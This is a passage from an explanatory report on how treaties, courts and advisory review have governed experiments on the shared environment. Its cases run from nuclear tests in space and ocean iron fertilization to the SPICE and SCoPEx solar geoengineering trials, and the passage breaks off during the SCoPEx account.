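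Other evidence suggests that the duty shapes conduct. Space agencies follow rules against contaminating other planets, which Listner counts as open compliance with an earlier sentence of Article IX. The Artemis Accords, a set of principles for exploring the Moon that the United States and seven partners first signed in 2020, repeat the commitment to due regard and let a signatory request consultation about harmful interference. Governments may also consult one another privately. Because the Soviet Union kept the secretary-general out of the process, such talks would leave no public record, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it seems that states rarely consult.

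The two views are compatible up to a point. Article IX probably makes it easier for governments to share information when they want to, and gives critics language to use against those that don't. But it has not visibly stopped or delayed an experiment that a military power wanted. Secrecy can't fully explain this. Starlink's orbits are public, and astronomers have complained about its satellites much as they once complained about the needles, yet no government has requested consultation on their behalf. Listner suggests that states see the low threshold as a danger to their own programmes, since a country that demands talks about another's satellites must expect similar demands in return.

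### Smoke, fallout and proof

For harm on the ground, governments have to rely on general international law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. Its basic rule comes from a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, which for years released sulphur dioxide that drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or let others use it, in a way that injures another state by fumes, if the case is serious and there is "clear and convincing evidence" of injury.

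The Trail Smelter tribunal ordered Canada to pay compensation for past damage and let the smelter keep operating under emission limits that varied with the season and the weather. The decision created no duty to assess or consult before building a smelter, and it required clear and convincing evidence, a standard that suits harm that has already happened. In June 1962 nobody could have proved to that standard that Starfish Prime would cripple the satellite Ariel, because physicists' forecasts of the new radiation belt differed by orders of magnitude.

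In May 1973, Australia and New Zealand tried to prevent French nuclear tests in the atmosphere over the Pacific by asking the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, to declare them unlawful. Australia argued that fallout landing on its territory "without Australia's consent" violated its sovereignty. If the Court had accepted that argument, any state downwind could have vetoed a test, however small the dose. France maintained that the fallout was negligible and refused to take part in the case.

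On 22 June 1973 the International Court of Justice voted eight to six for a temporary order requiring France to avoid tests that deposited fallout on the territory of Australia or New Zealand while the case continued. France tested anyway that summer and the next. It was unclear at the time whether such orders were binding, and the Court did not settle that they were until 2001. During 1974 French leaders announced that they would move future tests underground. In December the Court held, by nine votes to six, that these public statements bound France and so left it nothing to decide.

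The Court never ruled on Australia's argument about consent. The lawsuits may have contributed to France's decision to stop atmospheric testing, as did protests and progress in its underground programme, but their effects are hard to separate. When France resumed underground testing in 1995, New Zealand tried to reopen its case, arguing among other things that France had to assess the environmental impact first. The Court refused by twelve votes to three because its earlier judgment had concerned only atmospheric tests.

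### Assessment and notice before the activity starts

The International Law Commission's 2001 articles filled in the steps that Trail Smelter had left out. They rest on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable care that activities under its control do not harm others. A state's compliance depends on whether it took the precautions a careful government would have taken, not on whether harm occurred. The articles cover only harm that reaches other states through physical consequences. They are not a treaty, but courts and governments often cite them.

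Suppose a country wants to test a large release of reflective particles near its border. Before authorizing the test, it must have someone assess the possible transboundary harm. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the country must notify the states likely to be affected and send them the technical information behind it. It must then wait up to six months for their replies before deciding. Any of the states can ask for consultations to find a solution that everyone can accept, and they agree on a reasonable time frame when the consultations begin.

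If the talks fail, the sponsoring country may authorize the test, but it must take the others' interests into account. A neighbour that was never notified can also demand consultations, during which the sponsor should, where appropriate, suspend the activity for a reasonable period. If the states disagree about whether the sponsor followed the rules and cannot agree within six months on how to settle the dispute, either side can insist on an impartial fact-finding commission, whose findings are not binding. An objecting state therefore cannot block the test, but it can delay it and force a public examination of the facts, which is considerably more than Article IX offers.

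The articles also let a government withhold information vital to national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, as long as it cooperates in good faith and provides as much as it can. This exception might have covered almost all the information about a test like Argus.

#### Pulp Mills and the road along the San Juan

The International Court of Justice made part of this procedure binding on all states in 2010. Uruguay had authorized two pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina before giving Argentina the notice that a 1975 treaty between them required. In *Pulp Mills*, the Court held by thirteen votes to one that Uruguay had broken the treaty's procedural rules. It rejected, by eleven votes to three, the claim that Uruguay had broken its duties to protect the river. The Court ruled that declaring the procedural breach was a sufficient remedy, and the one mill that had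 been built kept running.

The Court also held that general international law now requires an environmental impact assessment if a proposed industrial activity may do significant harm across a border, especially to a shared resource. The state must complete the assessment before the activity begins and monitor the effects afterwards. But the Court let each state decide what its assessment should contain, and it found that the rules Argentina cited created no duty to consult the people living nearby. A sponsor can therefore satisfy the rule with an assessment it designed itself, if the effort is serious.

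The Court held that Uruguay had to wait while the treaty's period for negotiation ran, but could then build at its own risk. It rejected Argentina's argument that Uruguay could not build until the two countries agreed or the Court had ruled. A tribunal had explained the reason in 1957, in a dispute between France and Spain over the waters of Lake Lanoux in the Pyrenees. It held that a general duty to obtain agreement first would let one state block another from exercising authority over its own territory.

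A 2015 case shows how a court can correct a sponsor's judgment. Costa Rica had built a road along the San Juan River, on its border with Nicaragua, without a prior impact assessment. The Court examined the length of the road, the slopes and the closeness of the river, and decided for itself that the project had carried a risk of significant harm. Costa Rica had therefore broken its duty to assess, even though Nicaragua failed to prove that the road had caused significant harm. The Court added that if an assessment confirms such a risk, the state must notify and consult the states that may be affected. A court might apply "reason to believe" in Article IX in the same way if a case ever reached it.

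### The climate opinion of 2025

An experiment on the atmosphere may affect every state a little, whereas a mill or a road affects identifiable neighbours. In a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the Court recognised that the duty to prevent environmental harm extends to areas beyond national control. It applied that duty to the climate in a unanimous advisory opinion on 23 July 2025, holding that states must use all means at their disposal to prevent activities under their jurisdiction or control from causing significant harm to the climate system. Because the stakes are so high, it called for a stringent standard of due diligence, adjusted to each state's capabilities.

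The duty includes regulating private companies. The Court said that due diligence can require risk assessment, notification, good-faith consultation, attention to current science and, where the science is uncertain, a precautionary approach. It also held that states owe these obligations to the international community as a whole, so a state can complain about a breach without first showing that it suffered special damage. This is close to the position the Institut took on space experiments in 1963, though the Court was writing about greenhouse gas emissions, not experiments.

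The opinion gives no state a veto. Lawyers already generally described the duty to prevent harm as a set of procedures, and the opinion mostly makes those procedures more demanding. *Doesn't existing international law already prevent the deployment of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, similarly describes duties to assess the effects of putting particles in the stratosphere, consult affected states and reduce the harm, none of which prohibits a country from acting alone. A state that ignored these duties could face claims for reparation or for an end to the activity, but its accusers would have to show that the particles, rather than ordinary variation in the weather, had caused a particular drought or flood.

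They would also need a court with jurisdiction. Advisory opinions do not bind states, and the International Court of Justice can decide a dispute only between states that have accepted its jurisdiction, either in general or for that kind of case. France withdrew its general acceptance in January 1974, during the nuclear tests cases, and the United States withdrew its own in the 1980s. China and Russia have none in force. Britain is the only permanent member of the Security Council that still has one, and it has attached exceptions.

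## Treaties that ban or license a class of experiment

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. Their leaders could no longer authorize such a test without breaking the treaty or leaving it. This was a much stronger rule than the duty to consult that later went into Article IX of the Outer Space Treaty. For experiments that add iron to the sea, governments later agreed on conditions for a permit but kept the power to authorize them.

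### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

The 1963 treaty bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, as well as underground ones whose radioactive debris leaves the testing country. The ban covers weapon tests and "any other nuclear explosion", so a scientific purpose does not exempt an explosion. The treaty sets no minimum size, so it prohibits the small research explosions that Hess had favoured as well as large ones like Starfish Prime. A party also may not help or encourage anyone else to carry out a forbidden explosion.

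President Eisenhower had already proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in 1959, and in August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a draft treaty much like the final one. The Soviet Union rejected both. The two sides also discussed ending all tests, but they could not agree on inspections. With the instruments of the time, seismologists could not always distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. By early 1963 it was asking for seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union was offering three.

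The Cuban missile crisis had frightened the American and Soviet governments, and parents in many countries were worried about strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests that was turning up in milk and children's teeth. Both superpowers had also just finished large series of tests. In July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a ban that left out underground explosions, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in less than two weeks.

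The ban also required the superpowers to give up little. In the autumn of 1961 Kennedy's science adviser, Wiesner, had examined the Pentagon's case for testing in the atmosphere. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for Science and Technology (Wiesner)*, he quoted an expert panel's conclusion that testing only underground would not seriously impair weapons development, though some tests would become harder and more expensive. High-altitude tests were the main exception. Wiesner wrote that they would yield useful information about radio blackouts, but that the panel did not consider this information critical to any military system. Nine months later Kennedy approved Starfish Prime largely to obtain this kind of information.

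The same memorandum shows why the treaty had to cover space as well as air. Wiesner wrote that the military could test its largest weapons in space, with some delay and extra cost, and so avoid the political trouble that fallout caused. A ban on atmospheric tests alone might therefore have moved the biggest explosions into orbit, where they could have produced more radiation belts. The treaty banned tests in space too and allowed only underground ones.

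#### Checking from a distance

The treaty has no inspectors or monitoring agency. Each country watches the others with its own instruments, an approach that worked well for the kinds of explosion the treaty banned. In 1949 an American aircraft picked up debris from the first Soviet bomb a few days after it exploded. In 1958 experts from both blocs agreed in Geneva on the main detection methods, which were sampling the air for debris and recording sound waves, seismic waves and radio pulses. A week after the treaty took effect, the United States launched its first pair of Vela satellites, which carried X-ray, gamma-ray and neutron detectors for spotting explosions in space.

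The negotiators thus limited the ban to tests they could detect and left out the one environment where they would have needed on-site inspections. But detecting an explosion doesn't always reveal who caused it. In September 1979, a Vela satellite recorded a double flash typical of a nuclear explosion, far out in the southern ocean. A White House panel thought it was probably not a bomb, while many intelligence analysts thought it was and suspected Israel, South Africa or both. No government has admitted to a test there.

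The clause on debris also caused trouble, because underground explosions sometimes leak. In January 1965, a Soviet explosion meant to dig a reservoir in Kazakhstan threw up radioactive material that reached Japan. The United States asked for an explanation, and the Soviet Union played down the leak. Both governments preferred keeping the treaty to disputing every small violation, and small violations are easier to tolerate when a breach of the main ban would be unmistakable.

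#### The countries that stayed out

More than 120 states have joined the treaty, but France and China never did. France had exploded its first bomb in 1960 and China was about to build one, so the ban would have stopped them before they had finished the kind of testing the superpowers had already done. China denounced the treaty as a fraud. Together they went on to explode more than 60 nuclear devices in the atmosphere. France stopped in 1974, after Australia and New Zealand took it to court, and China stopped in 1980.

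The treaty did not slow the arms race much either. The United States carried out more nuclear tests after the treaty took effect than before, and all the later ones were underground. In 1991 many parties wanted to extend the ban to underground tests, but any amendment needs the approval of all three original parties, and the United States and Britain opposed this one.

The record is much better on the side effects that concern everyone. Nobody has exploded a nuclear weapon in space since November 1962, and the three original parties have kept their tests out of the air and the sea. The space ban has held without France and China because neither tried such a test.

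### ENMOD and the problem of intent

The next ban depended on the purpose of an act. From 1967 to 1972, American aircraft seeded clouds over Laos and its neighbours to lengthen the monsoon and muddy North Vietnam's supply routes. After reports of the operation came out, Senator Claiborne Pell called for a treaty against using the environment as a weapon. The State Department's *Documents on Arms Control and Nonproliferation, 1973–1976* shows that officials first proposed a review of weather modification's military usefulness. Kissinger promised Pell he would take the treaty proposal seriously, then relayed Nixon's request for a Pentagon study of the military aspects.

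The resulting treaty, known as ENMOD, opened for signature in 1977 and took effect the next year. It defines an environmental modification technique as any way of changing the Earth or outer space "through the deliberate manipulation of natural processes". That would cover almost every large geoengineering scheme. But the treaty forbids a technique only if the user has a military or other hostile purpose, employs it as the means of harming another party, and causes effects that are "widespread, long-lasting or severe". The negotiators recorded what they meant by these words:

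- *Widespread* means an area of several hundred square kilometres.
- *Long-lasting* means a period of months, or about a season.
- *Severe* means serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

Meeting any one of the three thresholds is enough. An army that seeded clouds over 50 square kilometres for two weeks and only made a road muddy would probably stay below all of them. Had ENMOD existed in 1962, Starfish Prime would easily have passed the thresholds for area and duration, since its radiation belt surrounded the planet for years. The test would still have been lawful under the treaty, because the Americans did not create the belt to attack Britain, and the damage to the satellite Ariel was a side effect.

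Peaceful experiments fall outside ENMOD for the same reason. Article III states that the treaty shall not hinder environmental modification for peaceful purposes, and leaves it to other rules to determine whether a peaceful project is lawful. A country that cooled the planet and accidentally disrupted its neighbour's rains would not violate ENMOD, even if a severe drought followed.

A party that suspects a violation can ask the UN secretary-general to convene a Consultative Committee of Experts, and the secretary-general must do so within a month. Any party may appoint an expert. The committee establishes facts and gives expert views but does not vote on matters of substance. A party that wants action must complain to the Security Council, where any permanent member can block it. No party is known to have asked for the committee. Fewer than 80 states had joined the treaty by the early 2020s.

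ENMOD has therefore never really been tested. Its committee could measure how far an effect spread and how long it lasted, but it would also have to determine intent, which is hard because a government can describe almost any military trial as research. The 1963 treaty avoids that difficulty by banning the explosion whatever its purpose.

### Two iron experiments

In large parts of the ocean, microscopic algae have most of the nutrients they need but lack iron. If a ship adds iron, the algae bloom and take up carbon dioxide. If the algae die and sink deep enough, their carbon may stay out of the atmosphere for centuries, but if animals eat them near the surface, most of it soon returns. From 1993 onwards, oceanographers tested this at sea in about a dozen experiments, with little public dispute.

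In 2007 Planktos, an American firm that hoped to sell carbon credits, planned to spread up to 100 tonnes of iron in the sea near the Galápagos Islands. It told American officials that it would use a foreign ship, so American law on dumping would not have applied. The company ran short of money before it could start.

Two treaties control dumping at sea, the London Convention of 1972 and the stricter London Protocol of 1996, which is meant to replace it. Both exempt material placed in the sea for a purpose other than disposal, provided this is not contrary to the treaty's aims. Ocean fertilization, such as spreading iron to feed algae, could fit the exemption. In October 2008 the parties to both treaties resolved that ocean fertilization was contrary to the treaties' aims and should count as dumping unless it was legitimate scientific research. They also promised a framework for judging research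 proposals.

In May of that year the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity had adopted a stricter rule. They asked governments to allow no fertilization until there was adequate science and a global system of control, except for small research studies in coastal waters.

#### LOHAFEX

The German research ship *Polarstern* left Cape Town on 7 January 2009 with 20 tonnes of iron sulphate for an experiment called LOHAFEX. Germany's Alfred Wegener Institute and India's National Institute of Oceanography planned to jointly fertilize about 300 square kilometres of the Southern Ocean and follow the resulting bloom for several weeks.

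Environmental groups protested that the site was far from any coast and that 300 square kilometres was not small. Germany's environment ministry agreed and asked for the experiment to stop. The institute replied that the October resolution allowed legitimate research and that the patch was tiny compared with the surrounding ocean. The promised framework did not exist yet, so there was no agreed procedure for settling the dispute.

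In mid-January the research ministry, which funded the institute, told it to wait. The ship kept sailing towards the site while the ministry obtained scientific and legal opinions from outside bodies, including the British Antarctic Survey. On 26 January the ministry allowed the experiment, despite the environment minister's objections.

The bloom did little for the climate because little extra carbon reached the deep sea. The water contained too little silicon for diatoms, algae with heavy glassy shells that sink well, and small crustaceans ate much of what grew. This result was useful because it weakened the commercial case for fertilizing that part of the ocean.

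Germany's review was quick, and the ministry could have enforced a refusal by recalling the ship. But the review took place after the ship had left port, when a refusal would have wasted the voyage, and the ministry also funded the sponsor.

#### Haida Gwaii

In July 2012 the Haida Salmon Restoration Corporation, a company owned by the village of Old Massett in British Columbia, spread at least 100 tonnes of iron compounds in the Pacific a few hundred kilometres west of the Haida Gwaii islands. Its chief scientist was Russ George, who had run Planktos. The villagers had voted for the project and contributed about C$2.5 million, hoping for more salmon and for income from carbon credits.

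The company had no permit. Canada's environment department said it had warned the company that fertilization was unlawful unless it was legitimate research. The project went ahead, and the public learned of it from the press in October. Officials searched the company's offices in 2013, but no prosecution is known to have followed. Satellite images showed a large bloom. Supporters credited the iron with big salmon catches the next year, but the ocean varies so much from year to year that a single release cannot establish that the iron caused them.

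The village voted for the project, which gave it some local consent, but the governing council of the Haida Nation disowned it, and nobody asked the other people who fish in the North Pacific.

### The 2010 assessment framework

The parties to the two London treaties finished their framework in October 2010, after LOHAFEX and before Haida Gwaii. IMO's *Resolution LC-LP.2(2010)* sets out the procedure. (IMO, the International Maritime Organization, is the UN shipping agency and the secretariat for both treaties.) The resolution applies to any activity whose "principal intention" is to stimulate the growth of algae and other primary producers, apart from ordinary fish farming and artificial reefs. As in ENMOD, intention matters, but it is easier to establish here because there are few other reasons to put tonnes of iron into the open sea.

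A government must first determine whether it is in charge. The ship's flag, loading port, experiment site, funding and scientists may involve different countries. The countries concerned should consult and choose a lead. If the experiment would take place in waters under one party's jurisdiction, that party leads.

The lead government then makes an initial assessment of whether the proposal is science. The researchers must state their hypotheses and methods, and explain why they can't get the answer another way. They must accept peer review and promise to publish. Economic interests may not influence the design, and nobody may profit directly from the experiment or its outcome, although researchers may pay for services and may benefit later from patents. A proposal that fails any of these conditions must be revised before it can proceed. The Haida Gwaii project would have failed this assessment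 because it planned to sell carbon credits.

An environmental assessment follows, in six parts:

1. The researchers describe the project, including who is paying, what they will add and how much. They also write an "impact hypothesis", a short statement of the consequences they expect.
2. They justify the site and record its normal condition, so that they can recognize a change.
3. They predict where the added material will go. A fertilized patch drifts and spreads, so the region it affects may be much larger than the one the ship treats.
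4. They predict what the material will do. They must consider toxic algae, loss of oxygen in deep water, the release of other greenhouse gases such as nitrous oxide, and "nutrient robbing", in which a bloom uses up nutrients that would have fed life downstream.
5. They combine the likelihood and size of each effect into an estimate of risk, and explain how uncertain it is.
6. They plan how to limit the risk, monitor the results and stop if the impact hypothesis turns out to be wrong.

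The fifth part leaves the most room for disagreement. In the framework's sample grid for rating risks, a moderate effect with a high probability is a high risk, and a mild effect with a low probability is a low risk. But a severe effect with a negligible probability may count as high, medium or low. The grid is therefore least helpful for unlikely disasters, where an optimistic sponsor and a worried neighbour would disagree most.

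The government may approve the experiment only when every earlier step is complete. By then it should have consulted all interested parties and notified countries that might be affected. The framework also states that "consent should be sought" from every country with jurisdiction or in the region of potential impact. This is stronger than a duty to consult, but IMO's text doesn't specify what happens if a country refuses. If the risks or uncertainties are unacceptable, the government should reject the plan or send it back.

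An approval covers a fixed period and area, and the government should publish it along with the assessment. Monitoring continues afterwards, and the government can change or revoke the approval if the results are bad.

IMO's *Assessment Framework* stresses that there is no size threshold, so even a small trial needs the full assessment. This prevents a sponsor from splitting a large project into exempt pieces, but it also burdens a small university study with the same paperwork as a large release.

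The framework would have improved on what happened in 2009, mainly by putting the review before the voyage. But scientific procedure cannot solve two remaining problems. The lead government may still be the sponsor, as Germany was, and the resolution does not bind the parties as a treaty does. Each country has to enforce it through its own law.

### The 2013 amendment

In October 2013 the parties to the London Protocol adopted an amendment to make these rules binding. It defines marine geoengineering as deliberate intervention in the sea to manipulate natural processes that could have harmful effects, "especially where those effects may be widespread, long-lasting or severe". The words "widespread, long-lasting or severe" come from ENMOD, but here they apply to peaceful projects.

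The amendment bars countries from allowing anyone to place material in the sea for a technique listed in a new annex, unless the annex says that the technique may have a permit. Ocean fertilization is the only technique listed so far, and only legitimate research can have a permit for it. A second new annex contains a general framework for assessing any technique the parties may add. The operative article prohibits only listed techniques, so adding alkaline rock to seawater, for example, will stay outside the amendment until the parties list it. IMO's *Marine geoengineering* describes the amendment more broadly, as a prohibition on marine geoengineering with exceptions.

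None of this is in force. Two-thirds of the Protocol's parties must accept an amendment, and it then binds only those that have accepted it, as the University of Oregon's *Amendment to Article 6 of the Protocol* explains for an earlier amendment. The Protocol has about 55 parties, so this amendment needs roughly 37 acceptances. Britain accepted it first, in June 2016, according to Marine Link's *UK First to Accept Marine Geoengineering Amendments* (2016). IMO's 2025 list, unchanged as of April 2026, names nine countries: Australia, Croatia, Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom. At about one acceptance a year, the amendment would take effect in the 2050s.

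The parties know that ratification is slow. IMO reports that at their 2025 meeting they drew up a work plan to obtain more ratifications, and IEAGHG's *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025* (2025) adds that countries were reminded there why acceptance matters. The parties also noted a growing number of activities at sea, some by private companies. IMO's *Notification of amendments to the LP 1996* (2013) confirms that the 2008 and 2010 resolutions continue to apply until the amendment takes effect. The United States belongs to the older Convention but has never ratified the Protocol, so the amendment would not bind it even after taking effect.

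### The biodiversity decision of 2010

The parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted a much broader restriction with much less legal force. In October 2010, in Nagoya, they extended their 2008 position on ocean fertilization to all climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity. They agreed that none should take place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and governments have properly considered the environmental, social, economic and cultural risks.

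The decision excepts small-scale scientific studies in a "controlled setting". These studies must be necessary to gather specific data, undergo a thorough prior assessment of their environmental effects, and respect the convention's principle that a state should not let activities under its control damage the environment elsewhere. The parties dropped the limit to coastal waters but did not define "small-scale" or "controlled setting". A balloon releasing a kilogram of particles in the open stratosphere might be small-scale without being controlled in the way a sealed laboratory is. It is also unclear whether a small outdoor trial counts as geoengineering, because the decision's provisional definition covers only techniques that work on a large scale.

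In the decision, the parties "invite" governments to consider this guidance according to their national circumstances and priorities. Campaigners usually call the decision a moratorium, which is stronger than its wording. It is not binding, and a government that ignored it would face criticism but no penalty. Hassan (2024), in *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity*, an account of a later conference, writes that the decision "discourages" large-scale geoengineering, which is closer to the text than "moratorium". The United States has one of the largest geoengineering research communities, but it took no part in the decision as a party because it signed the convention in 1993 and never ratified it.

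The parties nonetheless reaffirmed it in 2016, as EnviroNews Nigeria reports, and in Cali in 2024. ETC Group (2024), which campaigns against geoengineering, credits Pacific island countries with leading the effort in Cali, where the decision passed by consensus. Its *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024) points out that the new text goes beyond the old one by urging parties to ensure that the earlier decisions are carried out. "Urge" is a stronger verb than "invite", but the new text creates no permit, inspector or sanction.

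The parties met again in Yerevan in October 2026 and adopted nearly 50 decisions (Convention on Biological Diversity, *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature*, 2026). A week after the conference ended, HOME Alliance (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, was still calling on governments to uphold the "de facto moratorium" on all climate geoengineering. The phrase fairly describes what most governments say they want, but the decision it refers to does not outlaw every experiment.

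### What makes such a rule work

Of these rules, only the test ban has clearly stopped experiments that powerful governments had wanted to carry out. It had three practical advantages.

| Rule | Is the act easy to define? | Can outsiders detect it? | How many could do it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Yes: any nuclear explosion outside the ground | Usually, within hours or days | Four countries in 1963 |
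| ENMOD, 1977 | No: depends on hostile purpose and size of effect | The effect perhaps, the purpose rarely | Many governments |
| Ocean fertilization rules, 2008–2013 | Fairly: adding material to stimulate growth, with an exception for research | Sometimes, after the event, by satellite | Anyone with a ship and a few million dollars |
| Biodiversity decision, 2010 | No: many techniques, no agreed scale | Depends on the technique | Governments, universities and companies |

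A clear definition matters most when somebody wants an exception. After 1963, an official could decide whether a nuclear explosion in space was lawful without judging its purpose or likely damage. An official reviewing an ocean iron experiment must decide whether it is real science and whether its risks are acceptable, so a permit system needs competent reviewers as well as a well-written treaty.

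Detection deters people only if they expect consequences. Satellites could detect the bloom off Haida Gwaii, but algae also bloom there naturally, and the iron was already in the water by the time anyone outside the project looked for a cause. A permit requirement can partly make up for this by making the sponsor come forward before the experiment. That depends on the sponsor needing something the government controls, such as money, a port or a ship's registration.

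Having few actors is probably the hardest condition to replace. Three governments could settle the test ban because they carried out nearly all the tests, and even so, two others ignored it for years. Agreement among the leading states would not have been enough for iron fertilization, since a village of several hundred people could pay for a release five times the size of the LOHAFEX experiment.

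It also helped that the superpowers gave up little by accepting the test ban, and this may explain more than any of the three other factors. Wiesner's panel had concluded that they could get most of what they wanted from underground tests. Ocean fertilization researchers have no such substitute, because a tank or a computer model cannot reproduce an ocean food web. A total ban would have prevented LOHAFEX from finding out how little carbon sank, which is a good argument for permits in that field. The weakness of permits is enforcement. Germany could halt the *Polarstern* by instructing an institute it funded, while Canada warned a private company and searched its offices the following year.

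## Local consent and advisory committees: solar geoengineering trials

The three best-known attempts to test solar geoengineering equipment outdoors were SPICE in Britain, SCoPEx at Harvard and a sea-salt experiment in Alameda, California. They ended because of decisions by a research funder, a launch company, a city council and the scientists themselves, not because a treaty blocked them. None of the trials posed a significant physical danger, as several of their opponents accepted.

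### How the cooling would work

A large volcanic eruption throws sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the stable layer of air above the weather. The gas forms tiny sulphate droplets that reflect some sunlight and can stay up for a year or two because no rain washes them out. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo cooled the Earth by about 0.5°C for two years, according to *Public Engagement with Biotechnologies Offers Lessons for the Governance of Geoengineering Research* (Stilgoe, Watson and Kuo, 2013). Aircraft or balloons could imitate the effect, but somebody would have to keep replacing the particles. If the spraying suddenly stopped while greenhouse gas levels were still high, the warming it had masked would return quickly, which researchers call termination shock.

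Marine cloud brightening would work much lower in the atmosphere. Cloud droplets form around small particles, and ships could add more of these particles by spraying fine sea salt into low clouds. The same amount of water would then form more droplets, each smaller, which together reflect more light. With eight times as many droplets, each has half the radius, and their combined cross-section doubles.

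The trials were tiny compared with any real attempt to cool the planet. Stilgoe and colleagues' figures imply that the Pinatubo eruption released nearly 20 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide. *Stratospheric controlled perturbation experiment* (Dykema, Keith and colleagues, 2014) describes a plan to release less than a kilogram of sulphuric acid on each SCoPEx flight, about 20 billion times less than Pinatubo's release. The SPICE test would have sprayed 150 litres of water.

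### SPICE

The British team behind SPICE (Stratospheric Particle Injection for Climate Engineering) studied particles in the laboratory and on computers. It also planned to fly a helium balloon on a one-kilometre tether, pump water up a hose and release it as a mist that would evaporate before reaching the ground. In The Conversation's *Geoengineering trial cancelled*, team member Kirsty Kuo explained that the engineers wanted to record how the balloon and hose moved in the wind. They would use the data to check computer models, then use the models to design a 20-kilometre version that could deliver reflective particles.

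The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which was funding the project, could block the test. It set up a "stage-gate" review, in which an outside panel examines a project before it moves to its next stage. The panel found few problems with how the team had controlled the risks and complied with regulations. But it wanted the team to do more to explain the project's purpose, think through its possible uses and find ways to learn what the public thought.

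Watson, the volcanologist who led SPICE, wrote on his blog (2011) that the panel's decision in June let preparations continue while the team consulted more people. In September the team announced the test for October, and the funder then postponed it. Campaign groups had written to demand cancellation, but Watson said the funder had decided before their letter arrived.

Two social scientists, Phil Macnaghten and Richard Owen, reviewed the process in *Nature* that November. They thought the framework should have been in place before the project began, and that nobody should have announced a test date before the panel's criteria were met. Watson broadly agreed, but pointed out that the team had publicized the test to be open and was then accused of secrecy.

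During the delay, researchers interviewed 29 people, including 12 from environmental and humanitarian groups and 11 scientists, and held a workshop for 15. They had chosen people likely to be critical but constructive, so the answers do not represent the wider public. Stilgoe and colleagues report a surprising degree of agreement that the test posed no direct environmental risk but deserved more debate. One participant called the test "the imaginary made real". The universities' ethics committees had already approved it, on condition that it was safe and legal.

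In May 2012 the team called the test off, and Watson gave three reasons in a personal statement. First, no international agreement governed this kind of research, and he felt that demonstrating the technology was somewhat premature, though many of his colleagues disagreed. Second, a patent application for the balloon system, filed before anyone had proposed SPICE, named two of the project's researchers as inventors, and the team learned the details only a year into the project. Third, resolving these problems would take time, and the test was losing value because the modellers needed its data before the project ended.

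Stephen Salter (2012), an emeritus professor of engineering at Edinburgh, wrote to other researchers that the decision made no sense. He argued that a patent stops others from profiting from an idea but not from studying it, and that the team could have pumped water up the hose without releasing any. Scientific American's *Canceled* (2012), a reprint of a report in *Nature*, found no suggestion that anyone had acted improperly.

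The funder never refused permission. Its postponement used up time the test could not spare, and the researchers cancelled it themselves.

### SCoPEx

David Keith, one of the Harvard scientists behind SCoPEx, criticized SPICE. *Geoengineering as Collective Experimentation* (Stilgoe, 2015) quotes him calling it "a very misguided way to start experimentation", because it tried to make delivery cheaper when delivery was already cheap. Keith thought the real problems were who would control the technology and how it would affect the environment.

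SCoPEx was designed to study how particles released into the stratosphere would affect ozone. Sulphate particles provide surfaces on which chlorine compounds change into forms that destroy ozone, at a rate that depends strongly on temperature and humidity. Dykema and colleagues argued that a laboratory cannot properly reproduce these reactions, because the chamber walls interfere with them and lamps do not match sunlight in the stratosphere. They proposed using a balloon with propellers to release a small plume about 20 kilometres up and fly back through it to measure the changes. Later plans favoured calcium carbonate, the main ingredient of chalk, as the first material to release.

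Under the 2014 design paper, the experiment was to go ahead only with independent risk assessment and mainly governmental funding. By 2021, part of the money came from Bill Gates through a Harvard research programme, according to The Harvard Crimson's *SEAS Sun Blocking Test Flight Postponed*.

#### The committee

Harvard appointed an external advisory committee in 2019. The committee had no earlier body of its kind to copy, so it wrote its own rules. Scientific American's *High-Profile Geoengineering Experiment Shuts Down* lists five reviews in the committee's framework, covering engineering safety, finances, legal issues, scientific merit and "societal engagement", which meant finding out what the people affected thought and responding to it.

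The committee could only advise, but the laboratory of Frank Keutsch, SCoPEx's principal investigator, promised not to fly until the committee had formally recommended the flight to Harvard's management. This gave the committee something close to a veto, as long as the researchers kept their promise.

#### The flight from Kiruna

The team planned its first flight for June 2021, from a base near Kiruna in the far north of Sweden, to test the balloon platform's propellers, winch, power supply and communications. The platform would carry no particles and no equipment for releasing them. The team compared the flight with the 300 or more stratospheric balloon flights made around the world in 2019.

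The Keutsch Group had first planned to fly the balloon in the United States. It says its American balloon company withdrew because the company could no longer obtain launch services, and no other American operator could offer a suitable flight by early summer. The Saami Council's *Petition* says instead that Indigenous peoples in the United States stopped the project. Tom Goldtooth, who heads the Indigenous Environmental Network, alerted the Yaqui people near Tucson to an earlier plan and recalled that they were appalled. It is unclear whether their opposition affected the move abroad.

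The Swedish Space Corporation, the state-owned company that runs the Kiruna base, had the final say. In its *Comment on a planned technical balloon test flight for the Harvard University* (2021), the company said it would fly only if the committee recommended the flight and its own review found it legal and "ethically appropriate".

Kiruna lies in the homeland of the Saami, the Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia's Kola peninsula. Nobody from SCoPEx had consulted them. Oksanen (2023), in *Dimming the midnight sun?*, reports that in February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents Saami organisations in the four countries, heard about the flight from Goldtooth and the campaigners at ETC Group.

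On 24 February the council and three Swedish environmental groups wrote to the committee. In their letter, *Regarding SCoPEx plans for test flights at the Swedish Space Corporation* (Saami Council, 2021), they complained that the project had reached an agreement with the launch company without talking to the Swedish government, Swedish researchers or the Saami. They also objected to the committee, whose members Harvard had chosen. Almost all of the members lived in the United States, and none represented Sweden.

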